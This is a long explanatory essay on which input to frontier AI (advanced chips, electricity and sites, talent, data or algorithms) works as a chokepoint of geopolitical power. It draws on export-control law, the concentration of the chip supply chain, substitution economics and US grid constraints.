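# Which input to frontier AI is the chokepoint of power: chips, energy, talent, data or algorithms

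## What frontier AI is made from, and what makes an input a chokepoint

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building and running them takes advanced chips, electricity and sites for data centers, skilled researchers, training data, and algorithms (the methods by which a system learns). Governments have begun to use some of these inputs to exert power. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and China has since put export controls on raw materials that chipmakers need. These measures rest on the belief that whoever controls the right input can decide who gets the most powerful AI. Analysts disagree about which input that is, and some doubt that any input gives that much control.

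The best-known list of inputs comes from *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Buchanan wrote that "machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data", and he called computing power, algorithms and data the "AI triad". His example was GPT-3, an early text generator from OpenAI. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, that learned to predict the next word, then ran it on high-performance computers for days. Policy debate at the time focused on data and algorithms, but Foreign Affairs published the argument that computing power, which officials treated as a "boring commodity", was a source of leverage between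 nations.

The triad doesn't list people separately. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds them as a fourth input on which the other three depend. Neither list includes electricity as a separate input, an omission that is harder to defend today. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an estimate by the research organization RAND that AI data centers worldwide could by 2027 need almost as much power capacity as all of California had in 2022.

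### The five inputs at work

A developer needs these inputs to train a model, run it for users (called inference), and do the research that leads to the next model.

Chips supply compute, the computing capacity needed to train models, run them and do research. Training, in which chips pass huge quantities of data through a model and adjust its parameters a little each time, takes more compute than any other single job. Answering one user's question takes a tiny fraction of that, but popular services answer so many that running models already used most AI compute in the early 2020s, according to Sastry and colleagues. Amazon's cloud division put the figure at 90 percent of its own workload. Research also uses compute, for experiments and for generating synthetic training data, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A developer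 short of chips therefore trains smaller models, serves fewer customers and tests fewer ideas.

Electricity runs the chips and the equipment that cools them. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. A "site" is the land, the building, the permits and, above all, the connection to the grid.

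A model learns from data, and the kind of data changes with the stage of training. ARI distinguishes pretraining, which gives a model its general knowledge and uses trillions of tokens (fragments of words), from fine-tuning, which uses millions of curated examples. A further stage, reinforcement learning, teaches harder reasoning through millions of problems with known solutions, or through simulated environments where the model can practice. A finished model needs no more training data to run, though its users' conversations may help train its successor.

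Algorithms determine how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute and data. The standard example is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. Its inventors had roughly the same data and compute as their predecessors, so the performance gain came from the design itself. Better algorithms also make a finished model cheaper to run.

Talent means the people who devise the algorithms, choose the data and keep the machines working. Some have the ideas, others build the software that lets a laboratory try ideas quickly, and others keep tens of thousands of chips running in parallel without the job failing. Much of their skill is tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and which documents do not fully convey.

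### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

Since a model needs all five inputs, ARI concludes that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest one. This is a sound point about production, but it doesn't show which input gives power to those who control it. A *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage currently limits output, whoever owns it. A *chokepoint* is an input that some actor can withhold from others who cannot soon replace it.

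Electricity in the United States is a bottleneck and not a chokepoint. ARI describes energy as a "rate-limiter" on the growth of AI and blames slow permitting for delays to data centers. But American power comes from a great many plants on American soil, and no foreign government can turn them off. The shortage costs developers time without giving a rival any hold over them. (Imported electrical equipment is a different matter.)

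SWIFT is the reverse case. It is a cooperative near Brussels that banks use to send one another payment instructions. These are not scarce. In 2016 SWIFT carried more than 6.5 billion messages for some 11,000 institutions. Yet a bank without access to it can hardly do business across borders. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how the United States and its allies, when they agree, can use their legal authority to make SWIFT shut out another country.

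Five tests help to distinguish a bottleneck from a chokepoint. The test for a bottleneck is scarcity, which means that buyers want more of the input than they can get. Scarcity makes a chokepoint worse for the victim, who will find no spare supply elsewhere, but SWIFT shows that a chokepoint can exist without it. The other four tests concern control. Concentration is how few suppliers there are, and how few governments they fall under. Excludability is whether a supplier can serve one customer while keeping another out. Substitution is how well the excluded customer can manage with something else. Time to rebuild is how long that customer would need to produce a comparable supply at scale.

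The sanctions scholar Edward Fishman, in Goldman Sachs' *Global Institute Dialogues*, requires only that one country hold a dominant position and that there be few or no substitutes. For AI, it also matters whether the owner can withhold the input and how long the advantage lasts. An algorithm may have no substitute and still give its owner no leverage, because the owner cannot stop it from spreading. Time matters because a dominant market share can be brief. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), chokepoint power also depends on switching costs, how long a new supplier takes to qualify, inventories, and the time needed to build new capacity. A country with a two-year stockpile of an input, and a factory it can finish in eighteen months, has little to fear from an embargo, even by a monopolist.

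### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues asked a related question, which was what input a government could use to regulate AI. They chose compute because it alone combines four properties. It is detectable, since a large cluster fills an industrial building and draws as much power as a town. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated in a few firms. They rated the other inputs lower.

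| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Researchers | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Algorithms offer the sharpest contrast, because anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

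Sastry and colleagues made these judgments in early 2024 to answer a question about regulation. Two of the four properties, excludability and concentration, are also tests for a chokepoint. Detectability and quantifiability matter for enforcement, because a government that can neither find nor count chips cannot tell whether its ban works. The grid has no column for substitution or time to rebuild, though the paper notes that chip supply is hard to increase quickly. The row of "high" grades is therefore good evidence that somebody could withhold compute, but much weaker evidence of how badly, or for how long, those excluded would suffer.

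The grades can also change. The same paper predicts that leading laboratories will guard their methods more closely, and notes that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. If that continues, algorithms will become more excludable. Compute could become less excludable if developers learn to spread training over many small sites that are harder to spot.

### How control of a hub becomes power

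The idea that trade gives one country a hold over another is old. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints and industrial policy, traces it to the economist Albert Hirschman. In 1945 he described how a large state can steer commerce toward smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. Hirschman studied relations between two countries, while Farrell and Newman's theory of "weaponized interdependence" covers the whole network through which money, goods or information travel.

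Their argument begins with how networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections, since that is where the customers and the information are. Over time, even if nobody plans it, a few nodes become hubs that nearly everything passes through. European and American banks set up SWIFT in 1973 largely because they feared depending on a single New York bank's system. When SWIFT began carrying messages in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it; by 2016 it reached more than 200 countries. By then a bank that disliked SWIFT could not simply leave, because a rival service would be worthless until thousands of others moved too.

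A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state must have the hub within its physical or legal jurisdiction, and it must have laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Where several countries share the hubs, they have to act together. The second condition limited American power over the internet. Washington could make the big internet firms hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off.

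Farrell and Newman's argument seems to fit some AI inputs better than others. They worked out only two cases in detail, financial messaging and the internet, and mention supply chains as a likely extension. They exempt commodities that have many sellers and need no shared infrastructure, which seems to include most fuel and much publicly available text. Advanced chips look much more like a hub, and their production depends on companies in at least two jurisdictions outside the United States. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, and it cannot do so without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most precise way of printing circuits on silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines.

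Farrell and Newman argue that a network's hubs resist change in the short to medium term. They oppose the older liberal view that lopsided networks even out as others fill the gaps, but concede that networks may change in the longer term. Germany's response to Britain before the First World War offers some support for this concession. Britain had a near monopoly of the communications on which world trade ran and planned to use it against its enemies, so Germany tried to develop wireless, which needed no British cable. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* similarly argues that restrictions on AI supply chains lead in the longer term to stockpiling, substitution and parallel industries.

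### What a cut costs

Economists measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. The constant-elasticity production function turns that number into an estimate of output. For two inputs X and Z it reads:

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output and a is the weight of X. If X and Z both equal 1 when supply is normal, output is also 1. As σ approaches zero, the formula reduces to the smaller of X and Z, as with knives, where extra handles can't make up for a missing blade. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes X^a · Z^(1 − a).

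Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and an embargo removes 90 percent of Z. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10), or 1 ÷ 5.5, which is 18 percent of normal. The second column below shows output at other elasticities. The third assumes the victim responds by using ten times as much X. The last assumes the same cut in Z, with X back at its normal level, but gives Z a weight of only 5 percent.

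| Elasticity (σ) | Output left, equal weights | Same, with ten times as much X | Output left if Z has a weight of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% | 69% |
| 1 | 32% | 100% | 89% |
| 2 | 43% | about 300% | 93% |

When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input caps output no matter how much X the victim has. At 0.5, for example, even an unlimited supply of X would leave output at 20 percent of normal. At 1, ten times as much X fully offsets the embargo, and at 2, a victim that can buy enough X can produce well above the normal level. So the claim that good researchers can make up for missing chips depends on σ, as do forecasts of what happens when AI systems supply the research labor themselves.

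In AI, σ depends on which two inputs are being compared. Between chips and electricity it must be close to zero, since a chip can't run without power. Between compute and algorithms it is higher, because a better method can reach the same performance on fewer chips, though how much higher is disputed. It also tends to rise over time, as people cut off from an input find ways to manage without it. The function is most useful for stating precisely what people disagree about.

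It also shows why a supplier's power grows fastest as it nears monopoly. Take σ = 0.5 and equal weights again. A supplier who controls 90 percent of an input can cut a customer to 18 percent of normal output with an embargo. If the customer first moves 10 percent of its total purchases elsewhere, so that the supplier controls 80 percent, the same embargo leaves it with 33 percent. For a customer who depends on the supplier for only 10 percent, ending that dependence raises output under an embargo only from 95 to 100 percent. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger similarly conclude that a country's power increases disproportionately as it nears control of the entire supply, so a little diversification in the right sectors makes other countries much more secure.

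### Small inputs with great leverage

The last column of the table suggests that the chokepoint need not be the input that takes the most money. A shortage of an input with a weight of 5 percent hardly matters if a tolerable substitute exists. But if the elasticity of substitution is zero, output falls by 90 percent, just as it would for a major input.

Alfred Marshall gave the classic account of this in *Principles of Economics* (1890). He wrote that people want plasterers' labor only because they want houses, so the demand for plasterers derives from the demand for houses. If the plasterers go on strike, the most that builders will offer them is the price at which the reduced number of houses will sell, minus the cost of everything else that goes into a house. For example, suppose a house sells for £1,000, of which £20 pays for plastering. The strike makes houses scarce, and buyers go up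 to £1,050. Bricks, timber and other labor still cost £980, which leaves up to £70 for the plastering. That is three and a half times the old rate, though the price of the house has risen by only 5 percent.

Marshall listed four conditions for such a leap in price. The input must be essential, with no good substitute at a moderate price. Buyers must be unwilling to go without the final product. The input should make up only a small part of the total cost. And suppliers of the other inputs should have nowhere else to go, so that they accept less and leave more for the supplier who is holding out. Substitution tempers what Marshall called the "tyranny" of a single input. For example, builders use less plaster, or find people outside the trade who can do the work tolerably well.

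In AI, the materials and tools used to make chips fit these conditions better than the chips themselves. Chips fit the third condition poorly because they are the largest item in a developer's budget; IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Heavy rare earth metals are one material that fits better. Computing hardware contains them in small amounts, and China processed 99 percent of the world's supply in 2023, according to ARI.

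A plasterer on strike wants to sell at a higher price, whereas a government that refuses an export license wants to prevent the sale. But the margin that Marshall described still exists, and it works against the embargo because the buyer can offer a smuggler whatever it would have paid for the input, or spend that money on building its own supply. Similarly, Marshall limited the plasterers' case to short periods because supply adjusts given enough time.

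### Where the rival positions part

The most common view is that chips are the chokepoint. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that "In the end, it all comes down to compute". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also ranks access to chips as the most important ingredient, though Anthropic is a leading American developer and competes with the Chinese firms that chip controls hold back. Others point to electricity, which China can add faster, to the researchers and algorithms that get more out of the same chips, or to data that rivals cannot collect. Still others think the United States and China each have leverage over the other. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that a fixation on chips, cloud services and models is too narrow while China takes up positions lower in the supply chain.

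Much of this disagreement is over four questions. Have chip controls kept compute from the countries they target? How long would a country need to rebuild an input it had lost? If AI systems take over AI research, which input limits how fast that research moves? Could any one state or firm control a chokepoint without the consent of others?

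## The case for advanced chips

Those who see chips as the chokepoint often compare them to oil. IAPS argues that compute, like oil, is scarce, held mostly by a few firms and countries, controllable by governments, and a source of great economic and military advantages. Germany and Japan were short of oil in the Second World War, Japan partly because of an American embargo in 1941. IAPS notes that production of the best AI chips is even more concentrated than oil production.

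Compute brings an advantage, on the evidence that for more than a decade models trained with more of it have done better on tests of reasoning and mathematics, across several orders of magnitude. IAPS concedes that nobody knows whether this will continue. It also expects compute to matter more as AI agents improve, because a chip that runs a capable agent supplies labor, so a country without enough chips would also have a labor shortage.

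IAPS argues that more efficient methods don't make chips less important, because developers use them to train bigger models rather than to save money. Critics usually argue that better methods reduce the importance of chips. In late 2024, for example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4, then more than a year old, at about a tenth of the training cost. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, even argued that scarcity helps Chinese developers by forcing them to innovate. IAPS replies that if having few chips were an advantage, companies would be selling theirs, and universities, which have hardly any, would be leading the field. This rebuts the claim that a shortage helps developers, but it doesn't show how far better methods can make up for one.

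The AI Futures Project also concludes that chips are the chokepoint, after considering rival inputs. A country needs electricity for AI only once it has chips to power, and the group expects the United States to find enough electricity through 2028. Algorithms leak too easily between companies and countries to give anyone a long lead. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even two to four times as much talent would help China little.

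Going by the AI Futures Project's own numbers, though, Chinese companies seem to have less compute than American ones more because they spend less than because of export controls. The project estimates that controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which in 2025 were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. That would buy a quarter as much compute at normal prices, but only about 16 percent as much at the higher prices. The two causes aren't fully separate, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to raise the money.

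A cut in chip supply is more serious than that arithmetic implies because chips go out of date so fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60 percent of all the AI computing capacity ever installed is less than a year old. A country that lost its supply would keep its old chips, but within a year they would be a much smaller share of the world's total.

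### From design to finished chip

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides production into design, fabrication and packaging. Two other steps, making the lithography machines used in fabrication and the memory that goes into the package, matter as much for control.

Designers decide how to lay out billions of transistors, and their product is a set of files. Most of the specialized software they use comes from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and an American-based unit of Siemens. Nvidia is the leading designer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts its share at about half of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts its share of capacity at over 60 percent. IAPS's 2025 figure was higher, at 80 to 95 percent of the market, probably because Google then rented out its chips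 instead of selling them, which kept them out of the market.

Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, and Google's are becoming a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third fiscal quarter of 2026, with as much computing capacity as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s. That was double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's position is therefore less secure than its market share suggests. It matters little to a government which company leads, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American.

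A lithography machine prints a chip's design by projecting a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Older deep ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometers, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. To produce EUV light, a laser built by the German firm Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors, which another German firm, Zeiss, polishes to an accuracy of less than a nanometer. ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands, and each one can weigh 165 tons.

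ASML's monopoly depends in turn on two German suppliers, because the company has no second source for Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's laser. Without EUV machines, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, is stuck at the 7-nanometer generation, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. TSMC reached that generation in 2018.

Fabrication repeats a cycle of coating, printing and etching, layer by layer, for months. TSMC does this for nearly every designer. IAPS and *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) both put its share of the relevant market at about 90 percent in 2025, and according to Epoch AI, almost all AI chips now pass through it. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is building others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, so access to the machines can't fully explain TSMC's lead. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists experienced staff and know-how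 as a separate requirement, alongside software, equipment, materials and intellectual property. A factory has to get hundreds of steps right at once, and much of the skill is tacit.

Ordinary memory is also too slow to keep a processor supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking eight, twelve or sixteen memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make most of the world's supply. SK Hynix developed the technology first and had about 60 percent of the market in April 2025, according to Dean, who expected the other two to catch up. Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

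Packaging connects the processor to its memory. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, which lets data move between them far faster than it could across a circuit board. An H100 has one large processor with six memory stacks around it. TSMC also does most of this packaging, so a company that found another factory to make its processors might still have to send them to TSMC.

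### The tightest step in 2026

The price of Nvidia's flagship chip tripled in five years after inflation. IAPS cites this as a sign of scarcity, but it is weak evidence because the newer chips do much more. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as Nvidia's flagship of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The premium buyers will pay for faster delivery is better evidence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that wafers, memory and packaging were all severely oversubscribed in 2026, and that some customers were offering double the regular price.

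Memory was probably the tightest of the three steps, at least at the start of 2026. Epoch AI describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the most binding constraint in late 2025, when a Micron executive said the gap between supply and demand was the worst in 25 years in the industry. The same companies supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and AI demand raised the price of that memory too. There is too little evidence to rank the steps confidently for the rest of 2026.

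In April 2025, Dean forecast that memory and packaging would limit growth in chip production to about 65 percent a year. Dean was right about memory, but also thought wafers were very unlikely to be a problem before 2028, because AI chips had taken up at most 3 percent of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. By 2026, TSMC was spending more than $50 billion a year on new capacity and still warning customers that supply was tight, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* reports that ASML was forecasting supply restrictions by October.

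A bottleneck can thus move within a year or two, while control over the chain changes much more slowly. Three companies in two countries make HBM, so a customer refused by one can try the others. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so a customer it refuses has no other supplier, even in a year when ASML has machines to spare.

When every chip factory is full, each chip made for one country leaves one fewer for the others. The US has agreed to license exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters must show that their sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. The Institute for Progress doubts that exporters can show this, because the H200 competes with newer chips for at least one scarce input.

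### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Much of this work happens outside the United States, and the location of a factory or head office doesn't determine who controls the work. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a firm has its headquarters and where it produces. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its own firms and four located on its territory. Liu and Turobov argue that neither connection gives a government control unless it also has a law that lets it give orders.

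In the United States, that law is the foreign direct product rule. Ordinary export controls cover goods that leave American territory and foreign goods that contain enough American parts. This rule also covers some foreign goods with no American parts. A product made abroad needs a US license if it meets three conditions. It must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is. It must also be of a listed type, such as a chip above a certain performance level, and be going to a listed country or company.

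If a firm in Shenzhen designs a powerful AI chip and asks TSMC to make it, the US Commerce Department can block the delivery, even though the chip would go straight from Taiwan to China. TSMC etches and inspects its wafers with machines from three California companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so it needs a license from the department before it can deliver the chip.

Washington has no police power in Taiwan, but TSMC obeys the rule because breaking it could bring fines and the loss of its American customers, machines and spare parts. The threat works much less well on companies that have already lost these things. SMIC, for example, also uses American equipment, but it makes chips for Huawei even though the rule covers them.

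| Step | Main firms | Governments with legal reach |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| Lithography | ASML, with parts from Zeiss and Trumpf | Netherlands; Germany over the mirrors and laser; United States over American parts and technology |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan; United States through the foreign direct product rule |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea over the first two; United States over Micron directly and the others through the rule |
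| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan; United States through the rule |

The other governments in the table have powers of their own. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted customers in 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need their own government's permission to supply either firm, regardless of what the United States decides.

The Netherlands has the most independent position because ASML machines bound for China leave from its territory, where Dutch and European law apply. EUV machines are on the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Dutch government has not let any go to China. In 2023 it added a national license requirement for the more advanced immersion DUV machines, which use older technology than EUV but can still make 7-nanometer chips.

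American law covers some of the same machines, because they contain American parts and technology. ASML builds the EUV light source in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. From late 2023 until September 2024, when the Dutch government took over the licensing, ASML also needed American permission to sell two older immersion models to certain Chinese factories. Three months later, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls. It has thus preferred to persuade these two allies, and its policy depends on their continued agreement. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats compute as a joint project for democracies, with a "narrow window to pull ahead".

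Washington can also use export licenses as leverage over countries it does not want to cut off. CEPA compares a large allocation of chips to an agreement on military bases or nuclear cooperation. When American officials considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, they discussed where the chips would go, who would run them, and what the Emirates would have to promise in return.

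There are two main objections to relying on this power. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, warns that Chinese investment could eventually produce a supply chain beyond American control, and that traditional partners who worry about depending on the United States may want one. The second objection is that most of TSMC's plants are on an island that China claims, and a war or blockade could stop production for everyone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as that of the United States, so it might well suffer more. But in frontier AI, the United States probably has more to lose, because it receives most of the chips.

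### How the world's compute is divided

According to the most widely quoted figures, the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 15 percent. Epoch AI calculated these shares in 2025 by adding up the performance of the large AI chip clusters it knew of, so they leave out undisclosed clusters. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

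In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates by a different method. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show much about where they go next. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US takes over 70 percent of world AI compute, widening its gap with China"), adds a breakdown for the first half of 2026. A third approach is to measure the electricity the chips can draw. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes its figure for China from Epoch AI's database of chip owners, which went online in April 2026.

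| Source | Date | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Advanced chips suitable for AI | about 75% | about 15% |
| Epoch AI | May 2025 | Performance of known clusters | about 75% | 15% |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | Power capacity of AI chips | not given | about 11% |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Compute delivered since 2022, including chips that China makes itself | 72% | about 10% |
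| 何 | First half of 2026 | New compute only | 78% | not given |

The two Epoch AI totals come from different methods, and smuggled chips complicate any count based on customs forms, so the table doesn't show that China's share fell by a third in a year and a half. The American trend is easier to trust because both figures come from the same customs data. If the United States took 72 percent of all compute since 2022 but 78 percent in the first half of 2026, its share has been rising.

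China does better by number of chips, with about 18 percent of the world's total, according to 何, who attributes the difference to China's reliance on less powerful models and to export controls. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. A chip count is therefore a poor guide to what a country can train.

Another complication is that companies can use chips abroad. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024, China's four largest technology companies owned 9 percent of the world's AI compute, but China as a whole used about 14 percent. Dean got the higher figure by assuming that Chinese users had about half of the compute outside the two leading countries, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore.

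These shares are also a poor measure of how well export controls work. IAPS attributes the differences between countries largely to the cost of data centers, and less to controls. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the hardware for the largest system in March 2025 cost about $7 billion, and the cost of the leading system had been nearly doubling every year. Few countries have companies that can spend that much. The European Union had only 5 percent of the world's capacity in the 2025 count, even though it faces no American embargo like the one on China.

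### What spending can and cannot prove

IAPS and the AI Futures Project both use AI companies' spending as evidence. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor, a somewhat lower ratio than the one IAPS cites. In a broader analysis from January 2026, Epoch AI found that compute makes up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading companies that publish a breakdown. Anthropic's compute spending grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

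Companies with this much at stake presumably know what they need, so the spending is good evidence that compute is valuable to them. But much of it pays for answering customers' questions. A company whose sales double needs about twice as many chips to serve its customers, even if its research hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project wants to show that compute matters for inventing the next model, and the budget share overstates how much it does.

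Demand for chips also doesn't prove that anyone can withhold the supply. Fuel is one of an airline's largest costs, but no oil company could ground an airline by refusing to sell to it, because the airline could buy from many others. If ten companies in ten countries could each do what TSMC does, AI developers might spend just as much on chips, but an export ban by any one of those countries would achieve very little.

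In the production function from the previous section, a developer that buys its inputs at market prices, and starts from normal supply, spends a share of its budget on compute equal to the weight of compute in the formula. We can therefore infer the weight from spending, and put it at 60 percent, but we can't infer the elasticity of substitution. If an embargo removes 90 percent of the developer's compute, output falls to 16 percent of normal at an elasticity of 0.5, and to 35 percent at an elasticity of 2. Either result would be a disaster for the developer, so the high share does show that losing compute would hurt badly even if substitutes were fairly good. Whether anyone can impose that loss depends on the suppliers and the governments behind them.

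Spending is an especially bad guide to power within the chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that producing four leading designers' AI chips cost about $53 billion in 2025, including fabrication, memory and packaging. That is roughly an eighth of the $400 billion that Dean expected the world to spend on AI data centers that year. ASML's share of the $53 billion is small because a chipmaker spreads the price of an EUV machine over years of production. An AI developer would hardly notice if the machine cost twice as much, but without it TSMC could not make the developer's chips.

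## The case for electricity and sites

Chips need sites with enough electricity to run them, and some analysts think the United States will run short of those sites before it runs short of chips. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Executives have said much the same. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Asked what would do most to speed up the supply of compute, OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons", according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*.

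### How much power data centers want

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that American data centers of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. They expect 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent, with a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. Using 649 terawatt-hours in a year means an average draw of 74 gigawatts, roughly the output of 74 large nuclear reactors. They based the forecast on the equipment companies are likely to buy and did not model grid shortages, so the figures are for what data centers would use if enough power were available. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives a similar range of 9 to 17 percent. EPRI's forecast for 2030 is 60 percent higher than its previous one.

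Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) give a much higher forecast in *US Grid Constraints*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on chips and energy. They expect American data centers to add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. The 2030 addition alone would be larger than the average draw that Smith and colleagues expect from all American data centers combined. That difference is too large to be explained by data centers needing more capacity than they use on average.

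On the supply side, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count only firm capacity, the power a grid operator can rely on when the system is under most strain. Solar panels score badly because they all produce at the same hours and fade toward evening, so each new one adds less than the last. Four-hour batteries protect the grid against brief shortages, but once it has enough of them, the remaining danger is longer ones. By this measure, the US grid gains about 15 gigawatts a year, rising to more than 20 by the end of the decade, and its spare capacity falls below zero in 2027.

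The grid looks tight even without SemiAnalysis's demand forecast. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that NERC, which monitors grid reliability, expects summer peak demand in North America to grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, or about 22 gigawatts a year. Data centers cause only part of this growth. Smith and colleagues attribute a third of the growth in American electricity use up to 2030 to them.

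### Queues and sold-out factories

Anyone who wants to connect a power plant or a large data center must first apply to a grid operator or utility. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new project connected, find the lines and transformers that would overload, and quote a price for upgrading them. If the developer accepts, the utility builds the upgrades. Engineers usually study applications in the order they arrive, and when one applicant drops out, they may have to redo the studies for those behind it.

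The best data on these waits concern power plants. The American Public Power Association, summarizing figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that plants and batteries with 2,061 gigawatts of capacity were waiting to connect at the end of 2025. In the regions with data, a project takes more than five years from application to operation. Only 13 percent of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025. But Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median wait at 4.8 years for projects that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

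Data center developers wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. By October 2025, developers in Texas had asked to connect data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts, although the state's main grid had never supplied more than 85.9 gigawatts at once. The queue exaggerates demand because many requests are speculative or duplicates. Some developers apply before they have customers, and others apply in several places for the same project. Serious developers still have to wait in the same queue.

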